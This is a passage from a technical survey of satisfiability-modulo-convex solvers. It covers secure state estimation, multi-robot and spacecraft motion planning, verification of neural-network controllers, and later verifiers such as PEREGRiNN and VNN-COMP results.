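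By this rule, a set of five thermometers can tolerate two corrupted ones but not three, because three could all report 25 and outnumber the two correct readings. No system can guarantee a correct answer once an attacker controls half its sensors. In the 2014 speed tests, exactly half the sensors were under attack, just past this limit, so the theorem does not cover those tests. A solver can still find the true state in such a case if the corrupted readings do not all match the same false state.

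Those tests compared IMHOTEP-SMT with Gurobi, and the results were less favourable to IMHOTEP-SMT than those of the later tests against CPLEX. IMHOTEP-SMT scaled better with 20 sensors and between 10 and 150 state variables, but Gurobi scaled better with 50 state variables and up to 150 sensors. Shoukry and colleagues explained that each sensor adds one constraint, while each state variable makes every constraint larger, and that Gurobi handles many constraints well but large ones less well. A large number of sensors alone is therefore not enough reason to prefer SMC over a mixed-integer solver. IMHOTEP-SMT was always faster than a convex relaxation of the problem, which also returned wrong answers in several cases.

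The 2014 paper most clearly measures how much certificates help. Certificates that identify a small group of conflicting sensors reduced the number of iterations by a factor of 50 on average, compared with trivial certificates. A second type, which marks a group of sensors as honest when enough of them agree on a state, raised the factor to 75. The worst-case bounds do not reflect this gain. For 60 sensors with up to 20 corrupted, one of the settings tested, the bounds for trivial and small-group certificates are both about 8 × 10¹⁵ iterations.

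### Planning the motion of one robot

For motion planning, the modeller divides the workspace into regions with flat sides, leaving out any obstacles, and fixes the number of time steps in advance. A Boolean variable for each region and step records whether the robot is there. The Boolean constraints require the robot to occupy exactly one region at each step, start in the right region, end at the goal, and move only between neighbouring regions. The convex constraints link each state to the next through linear equations of motion, limit the control input, and keep the robot inside the region chosen for each step.

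Shoukry and colleagues first applied SMC to a quadrotor with 14 state variables. It flew through a space 4 m wide, 4 m high and 6 to 15 m long, divided into one-metre cubes, some of which were obstacles. SatEX with prefix-based certificates was faster than both CPLEX and SatEX with IIS certificates, and its lead over CPLEX grew with the length of the space. Z3 and dReal, an SMT solver for nonlinear functions, failed to finish within 15 minutes. These results are better evidence for SMC than those from the generated formulas, because the SAT solver can produce routes that the quadrotor cannot fly.

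Shoukry and colleagues next compared SMC with sampling-based planners, which grow a tree of randomly chosen motions until one reaches the goal. They used two versions of Syclop, which steers the tree with a coarse map of the workspace. One version grows the tree by a method called RRT, the other by a method called EST. The robot moved in a plane, and each coordinate was a chain of integrators. The control sets the acceleration in a chain of two, and the rate at which the acceleration changes in a chain of three. The table gives average times over 20 trials.

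| State variables | SMC | Syclop with RRT | Syclop with EST |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.0 s | 33.2 s | 0.6 s |
| 6 | 4.6 s | 3,216 s | 791 s |
| 8 | 7.5 s | over 1 hour | over 1 hour |
| 20 | 75.8 s | over 1 hour | over 1 hour |

The EST version was faster on the simplest robot, and SMC was much faster in every other case. However, the task suited SMC because the robot had to arrive with its velocity and all higher derivatives at zero. A convex solver handles this requirement as a few more equations, but random motions seldom meet it. In the largest cases, which have 20 state variables, the control sets the tenth derivative of position, so these cases test scaling and don't resemble an ordinary robot.

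### Robot teams and spacecraft docking

With several robots, the formula repeats these constraints for each robot and adds a minimum separation for every pair at every step. Planning routes to the goals took 0.33 seconds for two robots with four state variables each, 5.8 seconds for five robots, 26 for six, 143 for seven and 1,230 for eight. The seventh and eighth robots each multiplied the time by more than five. Adding state variables increased the time less, and four robots with 12 state variables each took 80 seconds.

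A harder task required four robots to meet repeatedly in one region and to split repeatedly into two pairs that visit two other regions at the same time. Shoukry and colleagues wrote it in linear temporal logic (LTL), a language for statements such as "always", "eventually" and "infinitely often", and translated it into Boolean constraints over a fixed number of steps. SMC took 444 seconds for four robots with four state variables each. On similar tasks, it took 1,335 seconds for five robots and exceeded the 30-minute limit for six. The five-robot version had 5,967 Boolean variables, compared with 255 for the simple task. Although SMC was designed for complex logic, here it reached its limits because of the logic sooner than because of the equations of motion.

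The docking mission has three phases. In the rendezvous phase, the spacecraft approaches until it is 100 m from the target. In the docking phase, it must stay inside a cone in which its sensors can see the port, keep its speed low, reach the port before an eclipse begins, and arrive at rest. In the docked phase, the joined pair moves to an assembly location before the mission ends. Each phase has its own linear equations of motion. The docking phase uses shorter time steps, and the docked phase accounts for the greater mass of the pair.

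Boolean constraints require the craft to either stay in its current phase or move to the next one. The published formula omits this rule for the docking phase, so anyone rebuilding the model should add a constraint that a docking craft must either still be docking or be docked at the next step.

Shoukry and colleagues also placed obstacles in the craft's way, and SatEX found a trajectory in 3.2 minutes. The craft descends to avoid the obstacles, climbs to the centre of the cone's opening and follows the cone to the port. The result shows that one formula can cover the whole mission. It does not show that SMC is a fast way to plan the mission, because there are no times from other solvers for comparison.

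### Later comparisons and newer planners

The most direct later comparison comes from an outside group, in *An Abstraction-Free Method for Multi-Robot Temporal Logic Optimal Control Synthesis* (Luo, Kantaros and Zavlanos, 2019). They wrote their own version of the SMC planner with Z3 and CPLEX and compared it with their sampling planner, TL-RRT\*. TL-RRT\* grows one tree that tracks both the robots' positions and their progress through an LTL task, and it steers new samples towards the next unfinished part of the task. For two robots, TL-RRT\* took 0.4 to 1.0 seconds on average, while SMC took 11.6 to 15.6 seconds. The first paths TL-RRT\* found were also shorter.

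Much of SMC's running time went to finding the number of steps the task needed, which was 17. Luo and colleagues started at 15 and added one after each failure. Starting at 17 cut SMC's time to between 3.5 and 4.9 seconds, which was still slower than TL-RRT\*. SMC beat two older sampling methods, and TL-RRT\* without its steering, in almost every setting. Its time also barely changed when the target regions shrank, whereas the older methods slowed down or failed because random samples seldom landed in small regions.

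In the same study, SMC went well beyond six robots, planning for 56 in about 22 minutes when given the right number of steps. The fastest version of TL-RRT\* took about six minutes, but a version that also tried to shorten the paths took 37. These robots moved in straight lines between points with no limits on acceleration, so each one added far less to the convex program than in the 2018 tests. The comparison therefore doesn't show how TL-RRT\* would perform on robots with many state variables, where SMC had its largest lead over sampling.

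Sampling planners for such robots have since become much faster by running on graphics processors (GPUs). Perrault, Ho and Lahijanian reported solutions in around 10 milliseconds on a desktop GPU in *Kino-PAX* (2024). Their newer planner, *Kino-PAX+* (2026), also improves the path after finding a first one. For a robot in three dimensions with six state variables (position and velocity), its faster setting found a first path in 2 to 11 milliseconds, while SST, which runs on a single processor core, took 2 to 35 seconds. For a quadcopter with 12 state variables and nonlinear equations, which SMC could handle only after linearization, Kino-PAX+ took 0.15 to 1.04 seconds. In *Fast Asymptotically Optimal Kinodynamic Planning via Vectorization* (2026), Gao, Lu and Kingston report competitive speeds from a GPU planner written with standard Python tools, which makes the approach easier to adopt.

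These times cannot be compared directly with SMC's 4.6 seconds for six state variables, because the maps, robots and hardware all differ from those of 2018. But they mean that SMC's lead over Syclop is no longer a reason to choose SMC for ordinary navigation. The main weakness of sampling is still that it cannot show that a problem has no solution. On one map with narrow passages, the faster setting of Kino-PAX+ found no path for a simulated aircraft in any of 100 trials, although the slower setting found one every time. SMC can prove that no plan exists, but only for the chosen regions and number of steps.

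Graphs of convex sets are more similar to SMC. Each node of the graph is a convex region, each edge is a permitted move, and the planner chooses the sequence of regions and the exact path through them at the same time. *Temporal Logic Motion Planning with Convex Optimization via Graphs of Convex Sets* (2023) turns an LTL task into a shortest-path problem of this kind. A mixed-integer solver can find the exact answer, but a faster method solves the continuous relaxation and rounds the result to a sequence of regions. According to *A Framework for Motion Planning with Temporal Logic Precedence Specifications* (2026), this faster method gives optimal or provably near-optimal paths in many practical problems. Unlike SMC, which avoids relaxations, this approach rewrites the problem so that the relaxation works well.

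The 2023 method also represents a path as smooth curves, which prevents a robot from cutting through an obstacle between two time steps. SMC's encoding can miss such a collision because it checks positions only at the time steps. *Signal Temporal Logic Motion Planning via Graphs of Convex Sets* (2026) extends the 2023 method to signal temporal logic, which can express deadlines, and applies it to a simulated humanoid with 30 degrees of freedom.

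Rounding also has limits. *Spatiotemporal and Multi-Robot Motion Planning on Graphs of Space-Time Convex Sets* (Tang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) added time as a dimension and tested 150 problems in which one robot had to avoid ten moving obstacles. Solving the mixed-integer program directly failed on every problem, and relaxing and rounding solved far fewer than the best methods. These searched over routes, solved a convex program for each promising one, and solved all 150 problems within 30 seconds each. They divide the work much as SMC does, but use a graph search in place of the SAT solver and estimates of the remaining travel time in place of certificates.

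For teams, Tang and colleagues plan one robot at a time and treat the robots already planned as moving obstacles. In simulation, this coordinated up to 100 robots within a minute. It is fast partly because the robots have speed limits but no acceleration limits, which makes the problem easier. Their fastest method also saves time by looking only a short time ahead for collisions, so it can fail even when a joint plan exists. SMC plans for all the robots at once, which is why it slows down so sharply as the team grows, but if it fails, that proves no joint plan of the length tried exists in the chosen regions.

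## Checking a neural-network controller with SMC

SMC can also help check a trained neural-network controller. In *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controlled Autonomous Systems*, Sun, Khedr and Shoukry (2018) studied a robot that moves in a plane among obstacles with straight edges. A laser scanner (LiDAR) measures the distance to the nearest surface in many directions, and the network turns the readings into a control input. The goal was to find starting states from which the robot never hits anything.

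Sun and colleagues' method checks a neural network together with the obstacles, the scanner and the robot's motion. Most verifiers at the time examined a network by itself, checking whether its outputs stay in a given range for a given set of inputs. Sun and colleagues argued that this is not enough to judge a robot's safety, because the same output, such as full speed to the right, can be safe in open space but dangerous next to a wall.

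The network consists of ReLU neurons. Each neuron computes t, a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, and outputs max(0, t). It is on if it outputs t and off if it outputs 0. Once every neuron's phase (on or off) is fixed, the network is an affine function, so a SAT solver can choose the phases and a convex solver can check the remaining constraints.

### From laser readings to safe starting states

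The laser readings complicate the check because no single affine formula gives a reading at every position. If a laser points right and hits a vertical wall at 10 metres, a robot at horizontal position p reads 10 − p, which is affine, but the formula changes when the beam moves past a corner onto another surface. Sun and colleagues therefore draw a line from every corner in the direction opposite to each laser, until the line meets an obstacle. These lines divide the workspace into regions in which each beam always hits the same edge, so all readings are affine in position. This requires the scanner to keep a fixed heading. For 298 lasers and 12 corners, the computation took 87 seconds and produced 142,487 regions.

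The method also divides the robot's other state variables, such as velocity, into short intervals. A region together with one interval for each of these variables forms a cell. For each pair of cells, an SMC formula then asks whether the robot can get from some state in one cell to some state in the other in a single time step. The formula contains the limits of both cells, the affine readings, the linear equations of motion and the weighted sums in the network. Each neuron, with input t, output h and a Boolean b for its phase, adds two implications, numbered (21) and (22) in the paper:

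b → (h = t) ∧ (t ≥ 0)

¬b → (h = 0) ∧ (t < 0)

All the constraints are affine, so the formula is monotone, and it needs no big-M constants.

The algorithm starts by assuming that every move between cells is possible and removes the moves for which the solver returns UNSAT. To save time, it first tests each cell against larger regions, which it builds from only a few of the lasers. If the robot cannot reach a large region, it cannot reach any cell inside that region. The algorithm then marks the cells that touch an obstacle or the workspace boundary as unsafe. It adds every cell with a possible move into an unsafe cell and repeats this step until the unsafe set stops growing. The remaining cells contain the safe starting states.

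The result is sound because the algorithm removes only moves that the robot cannot make. SMC's numerical tolerance does not affect soundness, because the only error it can cause is a mistaken SAT, which makes the algorithm keep an impossible move.

The method can still miss safe states, because it treats all states in a cell alike. Suppose every state in cell A leads to the left half of cell B, and only the right half of B leads to a wall. The algorithm marks A as unsafe, although no robot that starts there hits the wall. With smaller cells, the method misses fewer safe states but needs more checks. As in SMC's motion planning, the guarantee applies only at the time steps, and it assumes exact laser readings.

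### An example with two neurons

A very small network shows what the solver does in one of these checks. It has one input x between −1 and 2, and its output is

u = max(0, x) − 2 · max(0, x − 1).

Suppose the robot can reach a certain cell only if u is at least 1.5. Neuron 1 computes max(0, x) and neuron 2 computes max(0, x − 1), which gives four combinations of phases.

| Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Required x | Output u | Result for u ≥ 1.5 |
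|---|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | x < 0 | 0 | impossible, since u is 0 |
| on | off | 0 ≤ x < 1 | x | impossible, needs x ≥ 1.5 |
| on | on | x ≥ 1 | 2 − x | impossible, needs x ≤ 0.5 |
| off | on | x < 0 and x ≥ 1 | none | impossible for any target |

The formula has no solution, so the algorithm removes the move. The largest possible output is in fact 1, at x = 1.

Three of these conflicts depend on the target. With a target of 0.5, for example, x = 0.7 would work with neuron 1 on and neuron 2 off. But neuron 1 can never be off while neuron 2 is on, because x would have to be both below 0 and at least 1. The certificate for this conflict, b₁ ∨ ¬b₂, therefore holds for every target.

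### Recording conflicts in advance

Sun and colleagues collect such clauses in a pre-processing step for each region. They leave out the target cell and the equations of motion, run the solver on the remaining formula, and record every IIS conflict it finds. Later checks only add constraints, and adding constraints cannot resolve a conflict, so the recorded clauses remain valid for every target.

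The same step lists the phase combinations that can occur in the region. To find them all, the solver must also exclude each possible combination after finding it. An implementation must delete these exclusions before the later checks, which would otherwise rule out moves that the robot can make.

Pre-processing leaves very few combinations of neuron phases. For a network with 32 neurons in one hidden layer, only 11 of the 2³² (about 4.3 billion) combinations were possible in the region tested. The neuron counts appear to include two output units, which have no phases, so the true total is probably 2³⁰ (about one billion), which hardly changes the result.

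The cost depends more on depth than on the number of neurons. The table gives some of the pre-processing times.

| Hidden layers | Neurons | Possible combinations | Recorded conflicts | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 102 | 68 | 364 | 43 s |
| 2 | 102 | 58 | 5,629 | 293 s |
| 1 | 702 | 1,722 | 6,521 | 8,813 s |
| 3 | 62 | 45 | 72,051 | 12,620 s |

Sun and colleagues explain that conflicts among neurons in early layers rule out more combinations than conflicts involving later layers. A deep network therefore needs many more clauses to rule out a similar share of combinations.

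The conflicts recorded during pre-processing made later checks much faster. For a network with 32 neurons in three layers, testing one move took 389 seconds without them and 0.39 seconds with them, a speedup of about 1,000 times. Counting the 5.7 seconds of pre-processing, the speedup for a single check is about 64 times. Every check from the same region can reuse the conflicts, so the overall speedup rises towards 1,000 times as the number of checks grows. With pre-processing, the slowest check took 194 seconds, whereas 14 of the 17 networks tested exceeded the one-hour limit without it.

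Pre-processing is less clearly worthwhile for deeper networks. For a network with 62 neurons in three layers, pre-processing took three and a half hours, and a check afterward still took 59 seconds.

Sun and colleagues report times for the separate steps but no complete run that produces a set of safe states. Based on a rough estimate, a full run would likely be difficult. Their smallest map, with 8 lasers and 8 corners, has 111 regions, so testing every ordered pair at 0.39 seconds each would take about 80 minutes. With 118 lasers and 10 corners, there are 20,343 regions and more than 400 million pairs, which would take about five years at the same speed. Testing against larger regions first avoids some of these checks, but dividing velocity into intervals multiplies the number of checks.

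### PEREGRiNN and PolyAR

Two years later, the same research group built PEREGRiNN, a faster verifier that kept the convex solver but not the SAT solver (Khedr, Ferlez and Shoukry, 2020). It returns to the narrower question of whether a network's outputs meet a specification for a given set of inputs. The tool fixes the phases of neurons one at a time, starting near the input. For neurons whose phase is not yet fixed, it requires only h ≥ 0 and h ≥ t, which every ReLU satisfies. If this relaxed problem has no solution, no choice of the remaining phases can produce one, so the search backtracks.

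PEREGRiNN also minimizes the sum of the slacks h − t. In the two-neuron example, the smallest sum is 0.5, at x = 1, where the relaxed problem sets the output of neuron 1 to 1.5 instead of its true value of 1. All the slack is on neuron 1, so PEREGRiNN fixes that neuron next. It then finds that u is at most 0 with neuron 1 off and at most 1 with it on. PEREGRiNN therefore needs three convex programs and never has to fix neuron 2, while the SMC encoding needs four. An SMC user could get a similar benefit by adding h ≥ 0 and h ≥ t for every neuron, which could shorten the certificates.

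In a network with several layers, PEREGRiNN gives each layer's slacks a different weight, so that most of the slack ends up in the earliest layer that still has neurons without a phase. The search then picks the neuron with the most slack in that layer. Khedr and colleagues credit the weighting technique to the 2018 SMC paper in *Proceedings of the IEEE* (their reference [25]). SMC's prefix-based certificates instead push slack as late as possible.

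Like SMC, PEREGRiNN alternates between logical choices and convex programs and uses slack to guide the search. It drops the SAT solver and the learned clauses, and it no longer models the robot or its surroundings.

Khedr and colleagues tested each feature by replacing it while keeping the rest of the tool unchanged. With time limits above about 1.2 seconds, the weighted penalty proved more properties than equal weights or no penalty. Reversing the weights made the tool slower. Choosing the neuron with the most slack also worked better than choosing one at random or the one with the least slack. They left the larger networks at the larger perturbation size out of these tests because weakened versions of the tool often took too long.

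The main comparison used three networks that recognize handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, with 512 to 1,536 ReLUs. Each of the 300 tests checked whether small changes to the pixels of an image could change the network's answer. On average, PEREGRiNN was faster than nnenum by a factor of 1.25, Venus by 1.35, Neurify by 1.4 and Marabou by 1.85. With a limit of 300 seconds, PEREGRiNN proved 206 properties, and the next best tool, nnenum, proved 172. Neurify was faster on easy cases but proved no more than 150. Every tool ran on a single processor core, so the results are weak evidence about tools that run on graphics processors.

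*PolyAR* (Fatnassi and Shoukry, 2021) applies convex solving to polynomial inequalities that need not be convex. Its solver replaces each polynomial with a convex function that is never smaller, so any point that satisfies the new inequalities also satisfies the original ones. If there is no such point, the solver divides the space into regions where a polynomial's sign is positive, negative or undecided, and passes the small undecided regions to an SMT solver (Z3 or Yices) in parallel.

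### Neural-network verification in 2025 and 2026

The leading tools now rely mainly on bound propagation, which replaces each neuron with linear upper and lower bounds. In the two-neuron example, max(0, x) is at most 2(x + 1)/3 for x between −1 and 2, and max(0, x − 1) is at least (x − 1)/3. Together these give

u ≤ 2(x + 1)/3 − 2(x − 1)/3 = 4/3,

so u cannot reach 1.5. The calculation requires no choice of phases and no convex program. When the bounds are too loose to settle a question, the tool splits the problem into cases and computes new bounds for each, a method called branch and bound. Graphics processors can handle many cases at once.

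α,β-CROWN, which uses this approach, won the field's annual competition in 2026, settling 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with an AI coding tool, came second with 3,108. Eleven teams entered that year (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, 2026), up from eight in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, 2025).

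The networks are also much larger than those in the 2018 robot study. ACAS Xu, an old benchmark for aircraft collision avoidance, uses networks with 300 neurons in six layers. Three tools settled all 186 of its problems within the limit of 116 seconds per problem. The largest network in the competition has 138 million parameters, but size does not reliably indicate difficulty, since some questions about that network concern changes to a single pixel. Konstantin Kaulen proposed a benchmark of image classifiers that deliberately includes hard problems, and α,β-CROWN settled only 38 of its 60.

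Several tools still learn from conflicts. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, combines clause learning with a solver that uses bounds to detect infeasible phases. It settled 2,637 problems, but Ladner and colleagues counted 94 of its results as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample, compared with one for α,β-CROWN.

Proofs can guard against such errors and also supply the clauses. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (Isac, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) extended Marabou to produce a proof whenever it finds no counterexample. The core of the proof is a set of multipliers that combine the linear constraints into a contradiction, much like the dual variables in Xiao and Nuzzo's SMC certificates. Producing the proofs increased the running time on ACAS Xu by 5.7% on average. *PICID* (2025) connects Marabou to a SAT solver and uses these proofs to find the phase decisions that led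 to each conflict. The resulting clause serves the same purpose as an SMC certificate and has its own proof.

*Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) gives a general rule for reusing clauses. A conflict learned from one query remains valid for another query about the same network if the new query allows no additional inputs or outputs. The 2018 pre-processing fits this rule because it doesn't restrict the target, and each later check adds a restriction on it.

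The competition also changed its rules on numerical tolerance, which matters for SMC's SAT answers. In earlier years, a counterexample could count even if it didn't quite meet the specification, so two tools could give opposite answers and both be right. In 2026, a counterexample had to meet the specification exactly to prove another tool wrong. One that met the output limits only to within 0.0001 still earned points but couldn't prove another tool wrong. An SMC solution that is correct only up to δ would need the same kind of check.

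Most verifiers still examine a network alone, the limitation Sun and colleagues set out to overcome. In *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) call programming-language support for verifying networks inside larger systems a "nascent field".

Shoukry later worked on networks whose structure makes them easier to verify. With James Ferlez and Haitham Khedr, he developed a fast algorithm for two-level lattice networks, which are built from a set of linear functions. Ferlez also contributed a benchmark of such networks to the competition. In *BernBRS*, Albool and Shoukry (2026) studied networks that use polynomials in place of ReLUs. They write each polynomial in Bernstein form, in which the smallest and largest coefficients bound its values over an interval.

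BernBRS works backwards from a set of target outputs to the inputs that produce them. It computes an inner set containing only inputs that lead to the target outputs, and an outer set containing all such inputs. To tighten both sets, it splits the inputs or the ranges of individual neurons where the estimated improvement is greatest, and it uses a priority queue instead of a SAT solver to choose the next case to examine. Albool and Shoukry tested it on image classifiers with up to 2.3 million parameters and on a model of the Half-Cheetah, a simulated running robot, combined with its controller. The guarantee for the robot covers only a linearized approximation of its motion, and they assessed experimentally how well it carries over to the original simulator.
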